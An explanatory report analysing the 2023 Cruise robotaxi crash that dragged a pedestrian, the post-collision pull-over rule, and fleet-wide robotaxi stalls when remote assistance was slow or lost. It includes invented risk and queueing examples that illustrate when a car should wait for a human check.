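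It therefore took two mistakes to set the car moving. If the software had recognized a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop despite the faulty map. The car would apparently also have stayed put if the map had been right, even though the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. That ranking makes sense for repairing this particular car, but the map error is at least as worrying when judging the design, because a single wrong label made a harmless response dangerous. Koopman points out that map errors are inevitable and a safe system has to tolerate them.

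The car's wide-angle left camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under a car. This is plausible, but the public analysis does not describe the training data.

There were physical signs too. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and about two seconds into the second movement the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car. The software did not connect any of this with the pedestrian it had been tracking moments earlier. Exponent, which Cruise was paying for the analysis, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating".

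Koopman thinks the deeper fault was the decision to let a car move by itself after hitting something it presumed to be a person. He suspects that public anger about stalled robotaxis encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly. The public part of Exponent's analysis leaves out most of Cruise's reasoning and confirms only that the company wanted the maneuver to move the car out of active traffic if possible. The month after the crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and, according to NHTSA, reported that the car would have stayed still with the updated software.

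### Why it stopped after 20 feet

Quinn Emanuel says Cruise had programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet or one full block while looking for a safe place to stop, so the car could have gone much farther than it did. The day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told senior staff it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

The maneuver ended because of a misdiagnosis. As the car dragged her, its left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, and the difference built up until the software registered a fault at 5.8 seconds. According to the timeline in Luu's notes, one wheel was spinning on her leg, and the system misidentified the mismatch in speeds as a failed wheel-speed sensor.

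The supposed fault put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state. The company used five such states to rank how well a damaged car could still drive, from a minor problem that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of the main driving system. A serious enough state triggered its own stop, which in this case interrupted the pull-over, another fallback. The car never stopped in response to detecting a person.

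Exponent describes the result as an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman notes that this fits a degraded state in which Cruise's cars were designed to slow down gradually. The speeds support his explanation, since stopping from at most 7.7 mph in three seconds requires an average deceleration of no more than about 0.12 g, compared with 0.44 g when the car braked after hitting her. The stop that ended the dragging was gentle because the software was responding to a suspected sensor fault.

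The early stop is some evidence that layers of monitoring can limit harm nobody planned for. But the stop depended on how her body lay against the wheels. If all the wheels had turned freely, the car would probably have continued until it found an acceptable place to stop or reached its limit.

### What remote staff saw and could do

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona and did not supervise each car continuously. According to Koopman, they intervened only when a car sent a request for help, and the car's software determined whether to wait for an answer. On October 2, the car sent a request after the collision but did not wait for an answer.

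It also sent the center a three-second, low-resolution video clip with sound. Koopman calculates that the staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over. The video and audio seem to have reached them with a slight delay.

Two of them later described that night to a Cruise employee, whose notes Quinn Emanuel quotes. One recalled: "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps." The other recalled seeing that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not check either account. It learned of the two people only after Cruise's layoffs that December. One then declined an interview, and the other did not reply.

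The first account is also hard to reconcile with Exponent's reconstruction. In the reconstruction, the woman is on the Nissan's hood, then face down on the road, and the Cruise car's wheel runs over her less than a quarter of a second after its bumper touches her. That leaves almost no time for her to have been on the Cruise car's hood. Koopman accepts the operator's version. The operator may have confused the two cars in a poor-quality clip, or the reconstruction may have missed something.

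Accounts also conflict on whether remote assistance connected before the car moved. Early the next morning, Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, told colleagues in a message that Luu reproduces that the car had moved one or two lengths "before RA [remote assistance] connection". But West was repeating what he had heard in a meeting, whereas the second operator remembered seeing the car pull over. Cruise also told the DMV on October 16 that remote staff had been connected when the car moved forward and that the car had made the decision by itself. The operators' version is therefore more likely, though remote assistance could have connected partway through the movement.

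Even if that version is right, the staff had almost no chance to prevent the dragging. The car began to move again 0.05 seconds after stopping, before anyone in Arizona could have seen the first impact. Someone who connected at the five-second mark would have had less than four seconds before the car stopped by itself to understand a delayed and confusing picture, realize that a person was under the car and command a stop. They may have been able to stop the car remotely, since firefighters and police later asked them to disable it. West also mentioned an emergency stop ("e-stop") in the message, but not whether a person or the software triggered it. Exponent attributes the final stop entirely to the degraded state.

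Koopman proposes that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should either wait for remote confirmation before moving or have a safety driver on board. A person behind the wheel would very probably have felt the bumps and not moved the car. The remote staff received a similar view of the situation, but too late.

The remote staff's actions after the car stopped are easier to criticize. A bystander called 911 at 9:31 p.m., two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called, although the remote staff clearly knew that the car had hit someone. Because the bystander called so quickly, the omission probably delayed help very little that night, but on an emptier street nobody else might have called.

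Rescuers soon arrived and spoke to the remote staff through the car at 9:37 p.m. They repeatedly told the staff to keep the car still, and firefighters then freed the woman with heavy rescue tools. The remote link was useful here because it let the rescuers make sure the car would not move again while they worked beside it.

What the remote staff knew spread slowly within Cruise. The company's incident team rated the crash as a minor collision at 9:49 p.m. and did not raise it to the most serious category until 11:31 p.m. Contractors at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. But the first known message to Cruise's wider response team about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m. from Matt Wood, an engineer who had worked it out from the remote assistance center's data. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the remote staff until more than a week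 after the crash.

### What is known about her injuries

The woman survived. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that she had "multiple traumatic injuries" and was treated at the scene before going to the hospital. Fortune (2024) reported that she arrived there in critical condition and had since gone home. According to Mission Local (2024), she spent months at San Francisco General Hospital.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her onto the road. The Cruise car's bumper then hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her. Any of these three events could have caused life-threatening injuries before the car began to pull over. The car then dragged her along the pavement and stopped with its left rear tire on her legs.

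The dragging almost certainly added to her injuries. One contractor at the scene reported blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths behind the car, and a trail of blood along its path. The skin is consistent with scraping against the road, although some of it lay so far back that it may have come from the earlier impacts. The trail shows that she was bleeding as the car moved, but not which wounds the movement caused. She was already under the car when it first stopped, so she would have needed rescuing anyway, but the maneuver changed where the car's weight rested on her.

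Accounts differ on how much the dragging worsened the pedestrian's injuries. The DMV wrote that the maneuver increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" it. Koopman thinks it "undoubtedly" made her injuries much worse. Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter that it had led to "more grievous injuries". The DMV's wording fits the public evidence best, because Exponent did not analyze her injuries and no published medical account separates the harm caused by the Nissan, the Cruise car's first impact and the dragging.

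Cruise later reached a settlement with the pedestrian that Fortune put at between $8 million and $12 million. The terms are not public, so the sum does not show how much harm either side attributed to the 20 feet the car dragged her. In May 2024, Mission Local reported that her identity was still not public and that her condition after she left the hospital was unknown.

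## Deciding whether to move after a collision

On November 2, 2023, a month after the crash, Cruise recalled the part of its software that had made the car pull over. The recall (23E-086) covered 950 driverless systems. The filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), is the clearest public account of how its software determined whether a car moved or stayed put.

### What the recall changed

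Cruise's collision detection subsystem was software that detected a collision and then selected a response intended to minimize "safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was. The choice depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

According to Exponent's analysis, which Cruise filed with the CPUC, the software ranked severity by the likelihood of injury. The unredacted passages do not mention any adjustment for uncertainty in the software's assessments.

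Cruise defined the defect as pulling over when "a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This could happen after a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise wrote that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident".

That statement covers one crash, and Cruise described the remedy only as an update to the subsystem. The update may have made the software better at distinguishing frontal from side impacts, which would prevent a repeat of this mistake. Or it may have kept the car still after more kinds of collision, which would also protect people from mistakes nobody had found yet.

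Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before returning them to service. NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash in January 2025, citing the recall. By then, Cruise had stopped doing business and none of its automated driving systems were on public roads.

After three weeks of reviewing old driving data and running simulations, Cruise also concluded that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software* (James, 2023) reproduces a public statement in which the company repeated the figure and promised to make such events "even rarer".

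The crash came after little more than five million miles of driving. If the true rate was one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was about 40%. At one per 100 million miles, it was about 5%. A single crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it fits the pessimistic end of Cruise's range better. A hypothetical fleet large enough to drive two million miles a week would average one such crash every five weeks at the higher rate and about one a year at the lower rate.

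A rate per mile is also the wrong figure for deciding whether a car should move, because it combines how often a car hits someone lying in its path with how often the software then drives on. Only the second frequency matters once a collision has happened, and Cruise did not include it in the recall report.

### A rare error or a bad rule

One diagnosis of the dragging is that Cruise's rule was sound but failed because of a rare error. Most collisions don't leave anyone under a car. Clearing the lane afterward protects the people in the car and the drivers behind it, and road authorities commonly ask human drivers to do the same. Cruise's rule also called for an emergency stop in the dangerous case, a frontal impact with a possible person. A glancing blow to the side usually leaves the person beside the car rather than under it.

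On this view, the failure was in perception, because the software misjudged where the pedestrian was. Every part of an automated driving system, including the decision to brake, depends on such judgments. A rule is therefore not bad merely because it fails when its input is wrong, and the remedy is to improve the input.

The day after the crash, Matt Wood, the Cruise engineer who had worked out that the car dragged the pedestrian, planned to explain the movement to NHTSA as a "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover", according to notes that Quinn Emanuel quotes. Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help cars detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area closest to the car. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding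 the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

A competing diagnosis is that the defect was moving immediately on an uncertain judgment. The lidar detects people least reliably when they are close to the bumper, so the software is likely to misjudge the position of someone about to go under the car. The errors will be concentrated in the most dangerous collisions, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that moving immediately is safe.

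Even when the software made no mistakes, the rule also let a car drive on after hitting something that might be a person, if the impact was on the car's side. The point of first contact doesn't establish where the person is a second later, because someone struck by the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels. A car that stays where it is may also shield a person lying in the road from traffic.

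Regulators raised concerns about both the car's perception and its movement after stopping. According to a Cruise employee's notes, an NHTSA official said on October 13 that many at the agency were worried "that you didn't stay stopped". Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, understood the DMV's main concern to be that the car had not distinguished a person from another object beneath it. But the DMV also required Cruise to analyze whether moving after a complete stop was an unreasonable risk.

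Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on, which helps test the two diagnoses. Such a driver would stay put because they didn't know whether the impact was at the front or the side, or whether it involved a person. Better perception would have saved the pedestrian on October 2, but Cruise's rule would still have let a car move without checking the next time it misjudged a collision.

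An empty robotaxi has no driver who can get out and look, which is a reason for it to wait for someone who can look through its cameras. Real drivers often fall short of the attentive driver, as the Nissan's driver did by fleeing. Even so, it would be odd to drop the comparison with human drivers when it makes the car look worse, because Exponent relied on reasonable human drivers to argue that the first impact was probably unavoidable. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison in this way, from a highly proficient robot to an immature one to a reasonable human.

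Exponent's conclusion is compatible with pulling over after some collisions. A driver who clips the mirror of an empty parked van, with nobody on foot nearby, already knows enough to move to the curb. Cruise's rule was defensible for collisions like that. But when the car may have hit a person, the second diagnosis is better, because the rule required no check on a judgment that the software was poorly equipped to make.

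### Waiting until someone has looked

Koopman proposes a stricter rule that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves at all. Koopman adds that because the technology is immature, it seems unwise to let a car move itself after an injury crash without input from a human driver or a very fast response from a remote operator.

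To follow the first part of the rule, the software has to keep a record of the people it was tracking before the collision. If it loses track of one of them, it must treat that person as possibly under the car until it detects them somewhere else. A rule like this could have kept the car still on October 2, after the software lost track of the pedestrian.

The second part requires a remote worker to look at the scene and authorize the movement. On October 2, remote assistance connected within seconds and a camera showed the pedestrian's legs, so a worker asked to look for her before the car moved would probably have found her.

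A vaguer question might have failed, because a hurried remote worker who sees a "minor collision" label and a request to pull over could easily approve the request. It is unclear who made the mistake in rating the collision. Wood's planned explanation attributed the "minor collision" rating to remote assistance, but a message from West that Luu reproduces seems to attribute a low rating to the car. It would be safer to make the worker state where the person is than to ask whether the car may proceed. Koopman also warns that designers need to plan how a remote worker will understand an abnormal scene, perhaps through damaged sensors.

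Waiting has three main costs:

- **A blocked lane.** This costs little after a real injury, because rescuers and police will usually need the space anyway. It costs more when the car has only hit a traffic cone or a trash bag that its software takes for a possible person.
- **A second crash.** Another driver may run into the stopped car and injure its passengers, or push it over someone lying beneath it.
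- **Dependence on a link.** If the connection fails or no remote worker is free, the car has to stay until someone reaches it. On October 2, Cruise's first support staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive.

### How small the risk must be

A simple calculation shows when these costs outweigh the danger of moving. Let *p* be the chance that someone is trapped, *M* the harm of moving if they are, and *W* the expected harm of waiting. Moving is justified only if

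*p* × *M* < *W*, or equivalently *p* < *W* / *M*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped on a 25 mph street after a collision, with its hazard lights on, and a remote worker needs 30 seconds to check the scene. If someone is trapped under the car, moving it does 100 points of harm on average. If the car waits, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that another vehicle hits it during the check. Such a crash does 10 points of harm, so the expected harm from a crash is 0.001 points. Delaying the people behind adds another 0.001, so the expected harm of waiting is 0.002 points.

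The car should move without waiting only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.002/100, or 1 in 50,000.

A faster road or a fire changes the result considerably:

| Invented case | Chance of serious harm during a 30-second wait | Harm if it happens | Expected harm of waiting | Move only if the chance of a trapped person is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph street | 1 in 10,000 | 10 points | 0.002 points, including delay | 1 in 50,000 |
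| Freeway lane at 65 mph | 1 in 200 | 200 points | 1 point | 1 in 100 |
| Beside a burning truck, with a passenger who cannot get out | 1 in 20 | 200 points | 10 points | 1 in 10 |

On the freeway, the car could reasonably move after a bump that almost certainly involved only another vehicle, even if the software could not rule out that it had hit a person. Beside the burning truck, it could accept a substantial risk that a person was involved. But a fire justifies moving only if moving takes people away from it. If the robotaxi's own battery is burning, driving on does not help the passengers, who need to get out.

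The result for the city street holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. If a second crash were ten times as likely, the threshold would be about 1 in 9,000. If the remote worker noticed only half of all trapped people, waiting would be half as useful and the threshold would be 1 in 25,000. If the link failed and the car had to wait 15 minutes for field staff, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,700, assuming the harm from waiting grows in proportion to the time. Queues build up over time, so a long wait would probably do more harm than this assumes.

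After a collision with a pedestrian, the chance that someone is trapped is very likely higher than all of these figures. In the reports it analyzed, NHTSA found five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. One of the five was presumably the dragging. Five cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and the sample is biased because the dragging helped prompt the investigation. But even if only 1 in 200 such collisions trapped someone, the chance would be 250 times the threshold for the 30-second wait.

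A company that wanted its software to pick out the cases where moving is safe would have to show that the software lets a car move with a person trapped under it less than once in 50,000 pedestrian collisions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 such collisions without an error, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. No company could or should collect that many, so it would have to rely on simulations, which may leave out the same unusual situations that the designers overlooked.

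This favors a fixed rule over having the car calculate whether to move. On a slow street, a car that may have hit a person should stay where it is until someone has checked. Designers can set exceptions in advance for fast roads and for fires the car could escape by moving. The October 2 crash was an easy case by this standard because the street had a 25 mph limit and the car had no passengers who could be injured in a second crash.

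### Whether criticism of stalls encouraged the pull-over

Koopman suggests that Cruise let its cars move so soon after a collision "possibly" in response to public and official criticism of cars that had blocked traffic in earlier incidents. In his other paper on the crash, he writes that "one can imagine" such criticism leading to this design. He offers this as conjecture, and no published Cruise document confirms it.

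There is a little evidence that keeping traffic moving was one of the aims of the pull-over maneuver. Cruise said the maneuver was meant to minimize "other disruption" as well as safety risks. But three weeks after the crash, Vogt wrote publicly that the car had pulled over to avoid "causing further road safety issues".

The dates count against the idea that criticism in 2022 and 2023 was the original reason Cruise made its cars pull over after a collision. The recalled software goes back to October 26, 2021. Cruise had begun driverless rides in San Francisco only the month before, and the city's count of stalls reported through 911 calls starts in late May 2022. If the earliest recalled versions already included the maneuver, it came before the criticism. The criticism might still have led Cruise to extend the maneuver to more kinds of collision, or discouraged it from adding a wait.

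Cruise may instead have made its cars pull over out of engineering habit. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium already preferred parking out of the lane in 2019, and a former industry executive told Luu that people treat pull-over maneuvers as "magic pixie dust making AVs safe". If the industry generally assumed that the curb was safer, Cruise would not have needed public pressure to send its cars there.

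Cruise's internal records could probably settle the matter, but the public copy of Exponent's analysis omits their information about the pull-over rules. Stanford CIS notes that Cruise redacted even the number of exterior camera views, and asks what the company could gain by doing so.

Even if the conjecture is wrong about Cruise, an agency that penalizes every blocked lane gives companies a reason to move their cars after a collision. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified regardless of public pressure to keep roads clear. An agency that counts stalls could support this by excluding the time a car waits after it may have hit someone.

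### What Waymo's cars do now

Waymo still lets its cars move after some collisions. The company tells riders on its help page *What to do after a collision* that a car "may continue driving" to reach a safe place to stop, depending on the severity of the crash and other factors. The car notifies a support team, which reviews and confirms the crash. A signal on the car's dome light shows other people that the software has registered the crash, so they don't mistake the maneuver for a hit-and-run.

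Waymo's rule broadly resembles Cruise's, since the car's response depends on how severe the collision seems. Waymo doesn't specify on the page whether the support team's review comes before the car moves, or whether possible contact with a person rules out moving. Those two points would determine whether Waymo's rule satisfies Koopman's.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 gives some evidence of what robotaxis do after a collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). An empty Waymo was traveling at 17 mph near an elementary school when a 9-year-old girl ran into the road from between stopped cars. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right front headlight, and stopped in its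 lane almost immediately. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries.

A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Stopping, calling for help and moving only under human direction is close to what Koopman recommends. It was also a better response than the one on October 2, when Cruise's remote staff apparently never called 911.

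But this was an easy case, because the girl had got up and walked away, so anyone watching could see that she was not under the car. Cruise's old rule would also have required an emergency stop, since the car hit a person head-on. A glancing blow, after which the software loses track of the person, would be a much better test of whether Waymo's cars wait.

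## Keeping cars moving when remote help is slow or cut off

One robotaxi that waits half a minute for a remote worker usually does little harm. Other drivers go around it, and if the worker can't solve the problem, a field crew can retrieve the car. This no longer holds when dozens of cars stop at the same time.

The cars in a fleet run the same software, depend on the same servers and phone networks, and drive through the same weather, so a single cause can stop many of them at once. When that happens, there are too few remote workers and field crews to help them all. The stopped cars also block one another, so a working car can get stuck behind one that is waiting for help. Fortune (2023) reported that fog disoriented five Waymo cars in San Francisco in April 2023, and that the cars then blocked traffic.

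### Lost connections at Cruise in 2022

On the evening of May 18, 2022, Cruise lost contact with its whole fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal company documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to passengers, or use the system for moving stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said the stuck cars "were able to move over" thanks to their fallback systems, but did not answer questions about other times cars had stopped in traffic.

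On June 28, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after they lost contact with a company server. As many as 20 of them blocked the corner of Gough and Fulton streets for about two hours, until Cruise staff moved them by hand, according to a witness in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). Calvin Hu, a driver, told WIRED that he pulled up behind two stopped Cruise cars, with a third beside him, and then noticed that several more had stopped behind him. He was boxed in and had to drive over the curb of the median to get out.

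The cars actually lost connection in both outages, and in June this was apparently because of a fault in Cruise's own server rather than a phone network. An anonymous employee had written to the CPUC in May that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity". Two outages in six weeks make the claim plausible, but other stalls that summer may have had different causes. On June 21, for example, a passerby saw three Cruise cars stuck for at least ten minutes in the Tenderloin neighborhood, and nobody has publicly explained why.

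### The North Beach stall

On Friday, August 11, 2023, the day after the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo expand, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 595*. They stood with their hazard lights on in a district of bars, restaurants and narrow streets. Drivers behind them could not get past for about 15 minutes, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*.

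Cruise first blamed phone traffic from a large festival, saying in a statement that Oreskovic quotes that the event had caused "wireless bandwidth constraints" and delayed its connection to the cars. The festival, Outside Lands, was in Golden Gate Park, several miles from North Beach.

Five days after the stall, KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reported that Cruise had given a different explanation. Cruise said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote worker. Contact with more pedestrians delayed the car further, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers queued behind it. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had slowed its guidance to several cars.

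Supervisor Aaron Peskin replied that, regardless of how the cars got stuck, Cruise had admitted that its remote staff "couldn't communicate with the vehicles in a timely fashion".

The two accounts are partly compatible. The pedestrian explains why the first car stopped, the narrow street explains why others stopped behind it, and the slow connection helps explain why they stayed there for 15 minutes. The second account also fits the geography better. Thousands of phones in Golden Gate Park would mainly burden the network around the park, where several driverless cars did stall that weekend and a police officer had to drive one away. How they would slow a connection in North Beach is less clear. But both accounts come only from Cruise, which had just won a contested vote and had an obvious interest in blaming a pedestrian.

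Peskin was right that one pedestrian doesn't explain a 15-minute jam. But he didn't mention the people who kept interfering with the lead car, and they could have held it up even with a perfect connection. North Beach was therefore a case of slow help rather than a lost connection. Cruise told KTVU that when the network fails, its cars try to pull off the road and can drive without remote support, but that doesn't help much when a car is stuck behind another on a narrow street.

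### The blackout of December 20, 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive, citing the local utility PG&E, reported that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. In a filing the following month, Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m.

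Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a confirmation request to remote assistance and waits for the answer before crossing. This worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Mission Local reported groups of up to five cars at corners around the city. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and later brought them back to its depots in waves. It had begun recalling some cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power.

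Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) puts at up to 64. Waymo cautions that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, so dividing them by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. The crossings are also weaker evidence for the software than they look, because Waymo has not disclosed how many needed a remote worker's approval.

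The high share of cars that drove on shows that most were in working order, but a car counts as having driven on whether it stopped for two minutes or an hour. The city recorded seven cases of Waymo cars blocking public transit, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. Some cars also held up firefighters and an ambulance.

The city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to leave them. At a March 2026 city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. Another manager said PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

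Koopman called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). That is mostly right, since the cars could cross dark intersections and Waymo was slow to react when they stopped doing so. But the rule that made them wait was part of the system's design. Waymo told the CPUC that when its cars are uncertain at a dark signal, they act cautiously and wait until a remote worker has dealt with their request. It said it had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

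Before Waymo published its account, Smith had offered several other explanations:

- The power cut might have taken down all wireless communication. The surge in requests counts against this as the main cause, because the requests were evidently reaching Waymo, though some cars may have been out of contact.
- The cars' software might have rejected whatever the remote workers suggested. Waymo has not reported this, and its public figures can't rule it out for individual cars.
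- Waymo might have sorted and assigned the requests badly, which would cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. The company later told the city that it was creating a "triage-type" system, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, so there was probably room for improvement.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from that night were blocking others. Remote workers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

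### How quickly a backlog grows

A fleet can go from normal service to gridlock. Suppose, for example, that 300 cars share ten remote workers and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. Together the workers can answer 20 requests a minute.

On a normal day, each car sends one request every 30 minutes. The fleet sends 10 a minute, so half the staff are free at any moment and cars rarely have to wait.

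Then the traffic lights go out, and each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving. If all 300 cars kept driving, they would send 60 requests a minute, three times what the staff can answer. The queue grows, but it doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. The system settles when the cars still driving send exactly 20 requests a minute:

cars driving ÷ 5 minutes = 20 requests a minute, so cars driving = 100.

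The other 200 cars are stopped. At 20 answers a minute, each car waits about ten minutes, drives for five and then stops again. If the lights went out everywhere at once, 100 cars would stop within about three and a half minutes. If the power came back after the fleet had settled into this pattern, the staff would still need about 15 minutes to clear the queue.

| Invented change | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
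|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 200 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Half as many requests per car | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 200 cars parked off the street, 100 in service | Nearly 90 | About 12 | About 40 seconds |

The last row assumes requests arrive at random. Taking two thirds of the fleet off the street reduces service very little, because most of those cars would have been standing in traffic anyway.

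The example doesn't account for cars blocking one another, which would make the jam worse, or for cars meeting fewer intersections in slow traffic, which would reduce the number of requests. It assumes one worker for every 30 cars, which is somewhat generous compared with the one for every 43 that Waymo reported in February 2026. But Waymo's staff serve several cities, so many of them can help when only one city has a problem.

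Nobody outside the companies can work out where a real fleet would reach this point, because that depends on how often the cars request help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose this figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### Wuhan and San Francisco in 2026

On March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, Fortune, 2026).

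In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, one passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car had stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer, and after about 30 minutes the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy passing traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos from that night showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

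Police attributed the stop to a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection to Baidu's servers was more likely than a driving software failure. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that a lost connection triggered a minimal-risk stop. But Baidu had still not published the cause in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so a lost connection is probable but not confirmed.

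FintecDaily also reports that an unnamed industry insider considered the stop a deliberate safety measure and compared it to Waymo's stops during the blackout. This is a reasonable argument for ending a trip when the company can no longer reach the car, but a poor one for stopping in a live lane of a ring road. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car could apparently still drive, since it left the main carriageway once its emergency-call system responded.

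Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In early August it was back in three districts, as 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported.

In San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio after the fireworks on July 4, 2026. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed the congestion. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that the cars blocked traffic for hours. A robotaxi uses power even when it isn't moving, so a long enough wait can drain the battery of a working car, and remote workers can't help it after that.

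### Matching the remedy to the cause

Only the two Cruise outages of 2022 were clearly losses of connection, and no remedy would have prevented every stop.

| Fleet stop | Shared cause | Connection to the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, May 18, 2022 | Lost contact with the whole fleet | Lost |
| Cruise, June 28, 2022 | Lost contact with a server | Lost |
| Waymo, April 2023 | Fog | No reported loss |
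| Cruise, August 11, 2023 | Interference with the lead car on a narrow street | Slow |
| Waymo, December 20, 2025 | Dark signals and a backlog of requests | Apparently working, but answers were slow |
| Apollo Go, March 31, 2026 | Unexplained "system failure" | Probably lost |
| Waymo, July 4, 2026 | Congestion and empty batteries | No reported loss |

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing requests for remote help. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, and cars that meet dark traffic signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the invented example, cutting requests to one per car every 15 minutes of driving would be just enough for the staff to keep up.

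Some of those checks may have been useful. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop may drive against an officer's signals. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis partly because they had trouble with manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. No public evidence shows that the change after the blackout contributed to this, but a person looking through the cameras might catch this kind of mistake. Remote workers also make mistakes. In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

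A company can also give the car more authority to act when remote staff don't answer. At a dark signal, the car could wait for a fixed time, then cross if its software's confidence is high enough, or otherwise clear the intersection and look for a place to park. According to Markey's office, several companies already design their cars to seek a minimal-risk condition, typically at the side of the road, when they can't reach remote staff in time. A draft mandatory Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require the onboard system to handle the situation itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 数智研究社.

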